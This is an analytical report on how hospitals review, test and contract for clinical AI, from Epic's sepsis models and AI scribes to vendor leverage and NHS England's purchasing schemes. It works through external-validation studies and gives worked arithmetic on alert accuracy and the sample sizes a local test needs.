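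Interviews with 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023 also found wide variation. The researchers identified three approaches to governance and called only one of them well-defined, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. These are the hospitals most likely to have data scientists, yet even they lacked a common approach. But the interviews predate most of the current guidance, and practice has probably become more formal since.

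Committees receive more AI proposals than they can review. A report by the company Elion found that new proposals outnumbered committee decisions by nearly three to two at prominent US health systems. At that rate, a committee receiving 30 proposals a month would have a backlog of about 120 after a year. Two-thirds of the systems involved at least 15 people in governance, but over three-quarters had no more than two full-time staff to run it. An overloaded committee has a good reason to accept a vendor's evidence without testing it.

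Hospitals can save time by trusting familiar suppliers. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a plan to give applications from known and trusted vendors a quick review and higher-risk tools a comprehensive one. It makes sense to sort tools by risk, but familiarity is a less safe criterion because a hospital's most familiar vendor is often the maker of its record system, as it was for many buyers of Epic's first sepsis alert.

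Digital Health Insights reports that intake committees review the clinical tools that vendors openly offer, but not the AI features that appear inside dozens of products already under contract. A hospital could require vendors to give notice before they switch on a new AI feature, and could treat each notice as a new proposal.

The evidence vendors supply can be weak. An executive at Cedars-Sinai, a large health system in Los Angeles, said that many AI companies lack robust tools to validate or monitor performance on the hospital's own data. *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Cedars-Sinai built its own tools. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders in late 2025, 80% said vendors' claims were hard to verify without formal governance (Advisory Board, 2025).

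More documentation does not necessarily help reviewers. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that members of public purchasing panels in England said bidders supplied so much documentation, some of it excessively technical, that it hindered an informed choice. A committee with 120 proposals waiting would be better served by one page per product, with the same few measures on each.

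Reviews can miss costs as well as faults. Digital Health Insights describes AI tools that help radiologists see urgent scans sooner. The tools worked, but each needed training for doctors and new procedures for its notifications, and a missed notification could have legal consequences. One hospital leader pointed out that none of these costs had appeared in the business case that got the tool approved.

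### How hospitals review AI scribes

AI scribes, also called ambient documentation, record conversations between clinicians and patients and draft the clinical notes. They have spread faster than any other clinical AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used them in 2025, slightly more than the share that used AI to predict which inpatients would get worse.

An AI scribe's mistakes are harder to find than a sepsis alert's because a draft note has no single correct version. Old records show whether each patient developed sepsis, so an analyst can use them to count the alert's mistakes. A draft note can be well written and still leave out an allergy, or record that a doctor examined a patient's abdomen when the two only talked about it. Someone has to compare the draft with the recording to find such errors.

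Time and satisfaction are much easier to measure, since the record system logs how long doctors spend on notes and a short questionnaire can measure satisfaction. Research has also focused on these measures. Richwine and colleagues cite, for example, one scribe study of clinicians' experience of documentation burden and burnout, and another of how clinicians spent their time and how many visits they handled.

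McLeod Health, a large non-academic health system, ran one of the more careful selections of ambient AI vendors on record. According to *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, McLeod began in February 2024 by searching two commercial vendor listings. It ruled out companies over concerns about their data security, financial stability or ability to expand, and preferred those with plans to go beyond documentation. Between March and June, the four remaining vendors took tests that included a live simulated patient visit, designed around general practice, medical specialties and surgery. A 90-day pilot followed in October.

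The simulation was a good idea because everyone involved can know exactly what the patient said, which makes omissions in the note easy to spot. But the first round of screening assessed whether the vendor would be a sound business partner, and the study aimed to compare vendors on performance, usability and integration. A handful of simulated visits can expose a scribe that often makes mistakes, but not one that makes a serious mistake once in 100 notes.

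Surveys of success have a similar weakness. For *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Eric Poon of Duke Health and colleagues surveyed 43 health systems, all of which were developing, testing or using an AI scribe. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that 53% claimed a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation. According to the survey paper's methods section, this was the respondents' own perception. A health system could rate its scribe a great success because doctors went home earlier, without having measured the scribe's errors.

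Saving doctors' time and improving their morale are legitimate reasons to buy an AI scribe, and tired doctors writing notes at midnight make errors too. But a hospital can learn little about rare mistakes from doctors' satisfaction. Suppose a scribe gets something clinically important wrong in 2% of its drafts, and doctors catch four out of five of those errors before signing. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign a faulty note about once every 12 or 13 working days. That doctor might still describe the scribe as excellent, but a health system with 500 such doctors would file about 40 faulty notes a day.

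A hospital could measure this without a research department. If a reviewer compared 500 drafts with their recordings and found ten important errors, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 4%. At 15 minutes a draft, the work would take 125 hours, or a little over three weeks for one person. The hospital could then check how many of the ten errors remained in the signed notes. It would also need to check some notes that doctors had written unaided, since the scribe only has to do better than those.

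The AHA survey may not show how many hospitals do anything like this. Its form for generative AI gives "usefulness of generated text" as the example of evaluating accuracy. A hospital that only asked its doctors whether the drafts were useful could therefore honestly report that it had evaluated accuracy. AHA could fix this by asking separately about usefulness and about errors found by comparing the text with its source.

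In Everson and colleagues' data, hospitals with predictive models were most likely to use generative AI by 2024 if they did just one of the three kinds of evaluation on most of their models. About 61% of these hospitals already used it, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year.

Careful hospitals may wait longer to adopt generative AI, but for-profit hospitals could account for part of this pattern. They reported more testing of predictive models than other hospitals, and only 6.5% of them had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, while 51% planned to add it within a year. If a few large chains had decided to buy later, the survey results would look much the same as if careful hospitals generally waited. About 23% of the hospitals using both predictive and generative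 AI did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models, and they probably didn't test their scribes more thoroughly.

### How often a review stops or changes a tool

Nobody knows what share of purchase reviews in the United States end in refusal, a change to the product, or withdrawal. The American Hospital Association (AHA) survey is the only regular source large enough to measure these outcomes, but it has never included a question about them.

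CommonSpirit's committee has published one of the few counts of rejected proposals. Its 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the organisation's religious mission, and they have rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. This shows that committees do sometimes refuse. But judging how demanding this one is would require the total number of proposals, since 17 refusals out of 100 would suggest a much stricter committee than 17 out of 1,000. The count also doesn't separate tools that performed badly from those that cost too much or had no clear purpose.

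UW Health's figures give a rough refusal rate of one decision not to deploy against ten deployments. But one refusal at one academic centre is very weak evidence of how often the other 6,000 or so hospitals refuse.

Failed pilots are more common than published refusals. In the survey reported by the Advisory Board, 70% of hospital leaders had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, a poor fit with how staff worked, or gaps in the data. This figure counts leaders, so the share of pilots that failed could be much lower. If each of their hospitals had run ten pilots, a failure rate of 11% would be enough to produce the 70% figure. Two of the three causes, weak measures and gaps in data, may also reflect how the hospital ran the pilot more than the quality of the product.

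AHA could fill most of this gap with one more question. Hospitals would report how many AI tools they considered in the past year, how many they refused or withdrew, and how many they accepted only after the vendor changed something. They would also give the main reason for each refusal, with poor performance listed separately from cost and data security. Many might answer "don't know" at first, but a hospital that keeps an inventory of its AI tools should be able to work out the numbers.

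## Whether a test done elsewhere predicts performance in a given hospital

One lab or regulator could test a tool for every hospital if the tool performed equally well everywhere. But if performance varies widely, a good result from elsewhere may not predict how well the tool works locally, and each hospital has to test it itself. Epic's sepsis model is the best case to study, because researchers have measured one version or the other at about 30 hospitals.

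### The 2021 study at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version when researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested it on their own patients. They studied 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, during which the model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. They identified sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%), using criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came too late to help.

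The sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they ignored repeat alerts. Most of the sepsis patients it caught received antibiotics promptly. An alert could have helped the other 183 most, and they made up about one in 38 of the patients flagged.

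*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes much of the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data partly learns to predict what doctors will do. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

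A later study at the same hospital showed how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the first version on 77,582 stays in three ways:

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
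| Only those before clinicians began to test or treat for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same patients and the same model. A vendor could truthfully report the first row, but a nurse who wants to know something the doctor doesn't would care about the third, where the model did slightly worse than chance. Any comparison between hospitals therefore has to start by checking that they counted the same way.

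Emergency departments in Houston had a similar problem with late alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in 2023. The alert caught 42% of sepsis cases when alerts at any time during the stay were counted, but only 15% when an alert counted only if sepsis followed within six hours. Half of the alerts in patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

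### Results from other hospitals

A study tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using the same method at each. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients.

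The figures for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation only loosely. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, but a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had a much higher AUROC than one with a rate of 6.5% (0.70 against 0.60). A buyer therefore could not have predicted its own result from its sepsis rate alone.

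Some models keep their performance better than others. Across the studies Patel and colleagues combined, the first sepsis model averaged 0.65, well below Epic's range, and a model that predicts which patients are near the end of life averaged 0.76, while Epic had reported 0.89. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, but it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the seven hospitals in a Yale New Haven study. Epic replied that the research mostly concerned its first-generation models and that hospitals can tune its current sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

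The second sepsis model is clearly better, but its results also vary. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each of four health systems to catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the false alarms.

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
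| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan had the least reliable alerts. If the model had been equally accurate everywhere, MetroHealth's would have been the least reliable, because sepsis was rarest there. Using Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth would have expected only about 6% of its flagged patients to have sepsis, when the real figure was 20%. Michigan would have overestimated its own figure using MetroHealth's specificity, expecting 39% and getting 13%.

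All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients before switching it on, so tuning did not remove the variation. It may still help. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own tests, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may be why performance did not drop. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 at three Boston-area hospitals that ran the second version untuned, so much of the improvement probably came from the new model itself.

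Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the model in a way closer to a nurse's experience, by checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The usual method compares each patient's highest score during the stay with whether that patient developed sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.86 with the usual method to 0.62 with the hourly one, and positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

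The second version's advantage over the first did carry over to all four health systems. A shared test may therefore be a good way for buyers to compare two products, even if it doesn't accurately predict how many false alarms their own wards will get. Results from four large health systems are limited evidence for a rural hospital, but they are a good reason for a hospital still running the first version to try the second.

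### Why the results differ

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that no single test can establish that a model works in general, because patient populations and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

Sick patients are easier for a model to identify when most other patients are fairly well. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient has abnormal readings. A large referral hospital also has more patients who develop sepsis after days of treatment for something else, and Wong and colleagues think the model is worse at detecting those cases. The mix of patients also affects much simpler tools. The Wells score, which helps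 doctors judge whether an outpatient has a blood clot in a deep vein, did only slightly better than chance when researchers tried it on hospital inpatients, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

**Measurements and their timing.** Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its sepsis model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour, before they had a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them. At Emory the figure was 10%. Faster laboratory results would make the same software more useful.

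Models can also learn patterns in how a hospital works instead of signs of disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, pain and similar factors, as well as on scanner and X-ray priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on clues such as which scanner staff used, and those clues could relate to fractures differently at another hospital.

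**Definitions and coding.** Hospitals that bill differently will record different numbers of sepsis cases even if their patients are identical. Clinical definitions of sepsis also differ. In Mass General Brigham's silent trial, the same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under the one used for national disease tracking. These differences are as large as those between the four health systems.

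**Staff behaviour.** A common definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which then make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates at the four systems did not rise after the switch to the new version.

A model's behavior can change over time. At 24 hospitals, sepsis alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, 2021). Slower changes are harder to notice. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died.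 Its ability to rank patients by risk, which the AUROC measures, had not declined, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

### What a hospital can work out from a test elsewhere

A buyer can use simple arithmetic to correct for one difference between hospitals, which is how common a condition is. Suppose a lab reports that a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 stays at a referral hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, and for 1,000 stays at a community hospital where 2% do.

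| | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Cases caught | 42 | 12 |
| Cases missed | 28 | 8 |
| False alarms | 140 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 7.5% |

Nurses at the community hospital would answer nearly as many alerts (159 against 182) but find fewer than a third as many cases. A committee that saw only the lab's 23% would expect them to find many more.

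The calculation takes minutes, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If specificity at the community hospital were between 80% and 90%, positive predictive value could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Wong and colleagues found a wider range of specificities than that. The hospital can therefore use the calculation to reject an alert that would be intolerable even on optimistic assumptions, but it needs its own data to know how well an alert will perform there.

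### How many cases a local test needs

Getting that data can take a small hospital years. Only patients with sepsis reveal how many cases an alert misses, so they determine how long the test takes. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93 cases.

A hospital with 40 cases a year would need two years and four months. To check whether the alert worked equally well for a group that makes up a tenth of those cases, it would need more than 23 years, because it would see only four of them a year. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases for a proper test, which this hospital would need up to five years to collect across all its patients.

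Actual case counts can be just as small. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. In five and a half months, they had 102 cases together under the definition used to train the model, but only 19 under Medicare's quality measure. The three hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had 1,049 cases in 11 weeks, but only 77 were among Black patients.

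The hospital may not have to wait. It can run the model on two or three years of past records, if it has them in a usable form and the vendor allows it. But past records can make a model look better than it is, as Stanford's silent trials showed, and going back 23 years would mean testing the alert on patients whose care was very different from today's.

A local test can also be useful long before it is precise. If an alert that should catch 60% of cases catches only a third, as the first version did at Michigan, it will catch about 13 of the hospital's first 40 cases. The plausible range for its sensitivity would then be about 20% to 48%, which is low enough to show that something is badly wrong. But the hospital can't distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50% within a year.

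A hospital can measure false alarms much faster, because most patients don't have sepsis. If the 40 cases come from 2,000 stays, the hospital can estimate a specificity of 85% to within three percentage points in three or four months. A small hospital can therefore soon learn how much work an alert creates, while still unsure how many patients it misses.

### Combining shared and local tests

Neither a lab's test nor a hospital's own test is enough alone. A lab can pool enough cases to find a serious weakness. Each hospital can then adapt the model to its own wards, which takes far less data than testing it from scratch.

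A hospital can adapt a model to its own patients by recalibrating it, which adjusts the risks the model assigns. Suppose the model learned from hospitals where 4% of patients had sepsis, and the buyer's rate is 2%. If nothing else differs, the buyer should roughly halve the odds of sepsis for every patient, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 11%. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* recommends this kind of adjustment after testing a model across many data sets. Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients badly, because it leaves them in the same order.

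Epic's score is not a percentage risk, so the equivalent step is to choose a local trigger. A hospital can do part of this without any sepsis cases. If its nurses can assess 15 patients a day, it can record scores for a few weeks without showing them to staff and find the trigger that would produce about 15 alerts a day. It still has to rely on the lab to estimate roughly how many cases that trigger would miss.

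A silent trial is the best check for problems an assurance lab cannot detect, such as mislabeled blood pressure readings or late laboratory results. It also prevents alerts from influencing the orders later used to define sepsis. Large hospitals can also use one to measure missed cases. For a small hospital, a short silent trial is mainly useful for finding technical faults and counting alerts, which may be enough if a good shared test exists.

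Labs could make their results more useful by reporting the range across hospitals instead of a single average. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.91. The plausible range for that average was 0.89 to 0.93, but the expected range for a comparable model in a new setting was 0.66 to 0.98. A hospital that read only the first range would expect an excellent alert and might get a mediocre one. Buyers need to see the range for the product they are considering, though it should be narrower because the studies covered many different models, some tested on the same public data.

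Such a range also helps a hospital interpret its own small test. Suppose a lab finds that an alert catches 60% of cases on average, and that about two-thirds of hospitals fall within eight percentage points of that. A new hospital then finds that the alert catches 18 of its first 40 cases, or 45%. Alone, this result is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 60%. Combined with the lab's findings, it gives a best estimate of about 52%, with a range of 41% to 63%. This estimate is nearly as precise as one from a local test with 93 cases, but takes the hospital one year instead of more than two.

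A lab's test predicts performance in a given hospital only if that hospital resembles those in the lab's sample. Results from 20 teaching hospitals would give a rural one false confidence, so a lab needs some small hospitals among its sources. It should also collect data the way wards do, because unusually careful records can mislead buyers as much as sloppy ones. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in measurement between the test and everyday use can substantially change how well a model predicts.

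### When the vendor keeps replacing the model

All of these methods assume that the model stays the same long enough to test. At Mass General Brigham, the model's version and settings did not change during the silent trial. A tool that uses a large language model, such as an AI scribe or software that looks for signs of sepsis in nurses' notes, may change more often. If the vendor replaces the language model every four months, a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year will see about 13 with each version. A measured sensitivity of 60% could be wrong by 26 points in either direction. Combining cases across versions would give a more precise figure, but it would describe a mixture of models, most of them no longer in use.

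Even a busy hospital would be short of time. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a six-week live test of a sepsis tool, in which 139 of 754 emergency visits involved sepsis. That many cases is enough to measure sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. But by the time a hospital had set up such a test, checked the diagnoses and discussed the results, a version due to be replaced after four months might have only weeks left.

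A faster method is to keep a fixed set of past cases and run every new version on it before the switch. Suppose the set contains 200 patients with sepsis, and the new version catches five cases that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught. That is a net loss of ten cases, or five percentage points of sensitivity, and a split as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the hospital had tested the two versions on separate groups of 200 patients, a five-point difference could easily have been luck.

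This test is harder to run for an AI scribe, because reviewers have to check its notes by hand. A language model may also write a different note each time it gets the same conversation, so reviewers should check several notes per conversation. The hospital needs to update the cases as patients and treatments change, and keep the vendor from seeing them.

Frequent updates strengthen the argument for shared labs. A lab could test each version once, on the day the vendor supplies it, and tell every customer whether it is better or worse than the last one. Few hospitals could repeat that work three times a year. But a version that is better on average could still do worse with one hospital's note templates or its patients' accents, so each hospital would also need to check a sample of its own notes after the switch. Until the lab and the hospital have both checked the new version, the hospital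 should treat results from the old one as out of date.

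## Whether buyers can make vendors change

A hospital can test a sepsis alert properly, find that it misses too many patients, and still have to keep using it. The vendor has a reason to fix the alert or cut its price only if it would lose something by refusing. That depends mainly on whether the hospital can switch to another product and on what its contract entitles it to.

### Tools that come with the record system

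Four in five hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that makes their EHR. These hospitals may need to put pressure on the vendor they would find hardest to leave.

The choice of record system also goes with how much AI a hospital uses. According to Chang and colleagues, 90% of hospitals with the leading vendor's system used predictive AI in 2024, against 50% of hospitals with other systems. Some of this gap may come from differences in size and money, since large hospitals use more AI than small ones. Among the hospitals that did use it, the sources also differed:

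| Where hospitals got predictive AI, 2024 | Leading vendor's customers | Other vendors' customers |
|---|---|---|
| Their EHR vendor | 90% | 59% |
| Another company | 51% | 54% |
| Their own staff | 56% | 38% |

The leading vendor's customers do not depend on it for every tool. About half also used other companies' products, and more than half had built some themselves. For-profit hospitals depend much less on their EHR vendor, with 25% using its predictive AI and 79% using another company's. Chang and colleagues think there may be a competitive market for AI that does administrative work such as billing. There is less sign of one for AI that recommends treatments. Of the hospitals that had AI from their EHR vendor, 53% used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that relied entirely on other sources.

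A hospital may never decide separately whether to buy a tool that comes with its record system. Committees usually learn of a product when someone has to invite bids, sign a new contract or approve an invoice, and a bundled tool requires none of these. Someone in the IT department may switch it on after an upgrade.

Even if the committee reviews the tool, it has little to bargain with. Suppose a hospital pays its EHR vendor $10 million a year, and the sepsis alert comes at no extra charge. If the hospital switches the alert off, the vendor loses no income. A rival alert at $150,000 a year has to compete with one that appears to be free.

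The hospital could threaten to take its whole $10 million elsewhere, but the vendor knows that no sensible hospital would do so over one alert. The hospital would have to move its patient records, retrain its staff, and rebuild the connections to its laboratory, pharmacy and billing systems while still meeting Medicare's conditions on certified records.

Adding a standalone tool is far easier than replacing a record system, but it still takes work. Hospital trusts in England that bought AI for chest scans often had to connect it to each trust's imaging systems separately, because those systems differed (*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*).

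### What a contract could require

A hospital that can't credibly threaten to leave can still ask for rights in its contract. It has the best chance of getting them before it first signs or when the whole agreement comes up for renewal.

| Term | What the hospital could ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The information that ONC's rule required, again with every update | The figures are the vendor's own |
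| Testing and publishing | Permission to test the model on the hospital's records and publish the results | A small hospital may not have the staff to use it |
| Notice of updates | Two months' warning, with test results for the new version | The vendor may run one version for everybody and refuse to delay |
| Performance floor | A repair or refund if results fall below an agreed level | The two sides may disagree about the measurement |
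| Audit | Access to the vendor's version history, test records and complaints | Someone has to know what to look for |
| Exit | The right to leave without penalty and take the data along | It helps little if the alert is part of the record system |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays claims that result from faults in its software | The vendor can blame the hospital's settings |

Some of these terms already appear in official advice to buyers. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter written jointly with the UK's device regulator, advises hospital boards to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates its model.

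The performance floor needs the most careful wording. Suppose a vendor promises that its alert will catch 60% of sepsis cases, and a small hospital finds that it caught 18 of the first 40. The vendor could reasonably reply that an alert with a 60% catch rate might do that badly by chance, and it could also dispute which patients had sepsis. A limit on false alarms per 1,000 stays would be easier to enforce, because a hospital can measure false alarms within a few months. But the vendor could meet that limit by making the alert fire less often, so the contract would also need a check on missed cases, perhaps using results pooled from several hospitals.

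The floor also needs a remedy, such as a refund. A refund can't be calculated for an alert that has no price of its own, so the hospital should ask the vendor to price it separately, even within a larger agreement. A 20% refund on a $150,000 alert would be $30,000. That is too little to worry a large vendor if only one hospital claims it, but it could matter if 200 do.

Indemnity can protect a hospital's finances without changing its duty to patients. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that health organisations may still be liable for claims over AI products, but that a clear contract can reduce their financial exposure.

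Little is known about how often US hospitals get any of these terms, because the contracts are usually private. The national hospital survey is not enough to tell, because a hospital may report having information about its AI tools without having a contractual right to it. Official guidance and templates show only what a buyer should request, not what vendors accept.

A weak point in the argument that hospitals can replace ONC's disclosure rule with contracts is that a vendor no longer required to supply the 31 items can refuse or charge for them. A health system with 150 hospitals may persuade the vendor to supply them on its terms, but a rural hospital signing a standard agreement probably won't.

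Hospitals can make a stronger case to vendors for changes by keeping good records. Nonalgorithmic suggests logging which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. For example, a log showing that nurses dismissed 900 of the last 1,000 alerts is stronger evidence than a report that nurses find the alerts annoying.

### Why Epic replaced its sepsis model

The best-known example of a vendor changing clinical AI after criticism is Epic's sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a study in which the model performed far worse than Epic had reported, and in 2022 Epic released a better version.

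Researchers had the clearest part in this, because they published figures that contradicted the vendor's and that any other customer could read. They could do so because they worked for a customer. Michigan's hospital had been running the model and had the scores and patient records needed to check it, whereas an outsider would probably have needed help from Epic or one of its customers. The case is therefore a strong argument for the right to test and publish.

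There is much less evidence that buyers used their purchasing power. Many hospitals were still running the first version three years after its replacement came out. No hospital is known to have left Epic over the alert. Large customers may have complained in private, and Epic may have taken them seriously, but its sales gave it little reason to hurry.

News coverage brought the Michigan findings to hospital managers who don't read medical journals and probably made the episode more embarrassing for Epic. Because the coverage was about the research, its effect can't be separated from that of the research.

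The timing also makes it unclear how much outside pressure mattered. About a year is a fairly short time to design, test and release a new type of model, so Epic may have begun work before the study appeared. The criticism could have sped up or shaped the change without originally prompting it. Only Epic's own account of when and why it began the work could settle the question.

CommonSpirit Health's decision to drop an AI scribe vendor over the use of patient data is a clearer case of a buyer using its power. CommonSpirit was a very large customer, its contract was up for renegotiation, and it could choose from several other scribes. A small hospital whose alert comes with its record system has none of these advantages. It is harder to find public examples of a vendor lowering its price because a tool performed badly, perhaps because prices are usually confidential too.

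### What the NHS in England can demand

If individual hospitals are too small to influence vendors, a much larger buyer might do better. The National Health Service (NHS) in England is a useful test because national bodies can set conditions for selling to its hospitals, although the trusts that run the hospitals usually sign their own contracts.

Vendors of digital health products go through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national checklist covering clinical safety, data protection, security and how well a product works with other systems. Two clinical safety standards divide the work of finding hazards between the vendor, which follows DCB0129, and the organisation using the product, which follows DCB0160. For an AI scribe, the vendor might identify the risk that a draft note omits an allergy. The hospital might add that its doctors sign notes in a hurry at the end of a clinic,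 and decide how to check the notes.

DCB0160 requires the hospital to produce a log of hazards, a written case for why the product is safe enough to use, and a plan for monitoring it. The standard requires a process for managing risk but does not set a minimum accuracy. US hospitals have no equivalent national duty for most clinical AI.

For AI scribes, NHS England has gone further by setting up a registry of vendors. Applicants needed a current assessment against the national checklist and Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk category (NHS England, 2025). They also had to supply evidence of benefit in NHS care (HTN, *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*, 2026).

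At least one vendor responded quickly after NHS England sent out a notice about its requirements for scribes on 9 June 2025. Nine days later, *T-Pro (2025)* published a letter stating that its scribe complied and was going through Class 1 registration. By January 2026, T-Pro was one of the 19 vendors on the registry. The company may have started registering before the notice, but the letter shows that it wanted customers to know about the registration.

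The registry is much weaker as a test of whether scribes work. Vendors certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their applications are complete, so a listing does not prove that a scribe is accurate. NHS England endorses none of the vendors, and its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which has since grown to 30 vendors, leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation.

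The device requirement has also become less firm. In July 2026 the UK regulator decided that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England's guidance now asks for device registration where it applies. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, had found scribes making those mistakes. Checking that an application is complete would not reveal them.

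Other parts of the scribe guidance give buyers more practical protection. Vendors can't use a pilot to avoid the requirements, and pilots can last no more than four months. Hospitals should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the vendor. They should also check whether the scribe works with different accents and speech impairments, which could give them an early warning if it serves some patients badly.

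### Buying chest-imaging AI in England

In one programme, 66 of England's 124 acute NHS hospital trusts pooled their purchasing of AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. They bought through regional imaging networks, with £21 million of national funding. University College London led a study of how the programme went.

Vendors first had to qualify for a national purchasing list by providing evidence on matters including cybersecurity, compliance with device rules, price, and the ability to supply several hospitals (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*). The networks then chose among the vendors that bid.

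Competition was strong, with sixteen vendors bidding for the ten networks in the study and each network receiving between four and nine bids. Only two vendors won, one supplying six networks and the other three, while the tenth network was still deciding. A vendor that lost a network lost several hospitals at once, a bigger penalty than one US committee can usually impose.

The networks were also willing to pay for quality. They gave quality 40% to 80% of the marks and price 20% to 50%. In most networks, the winner came first for quality but did less well on price. Panels scored the bids independently, which helped when clinicians favoured a company they already knew.

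But the panels were not always well placed to judge quality. Some panels relied on documents alone, and some members doubted they could tell the bids apart. Bids often ignored the local IT systems that the networks had described. Equality was a compulsory criterion, but it rarely affected who won, and some people involved saw it as a box-ticking exercise.

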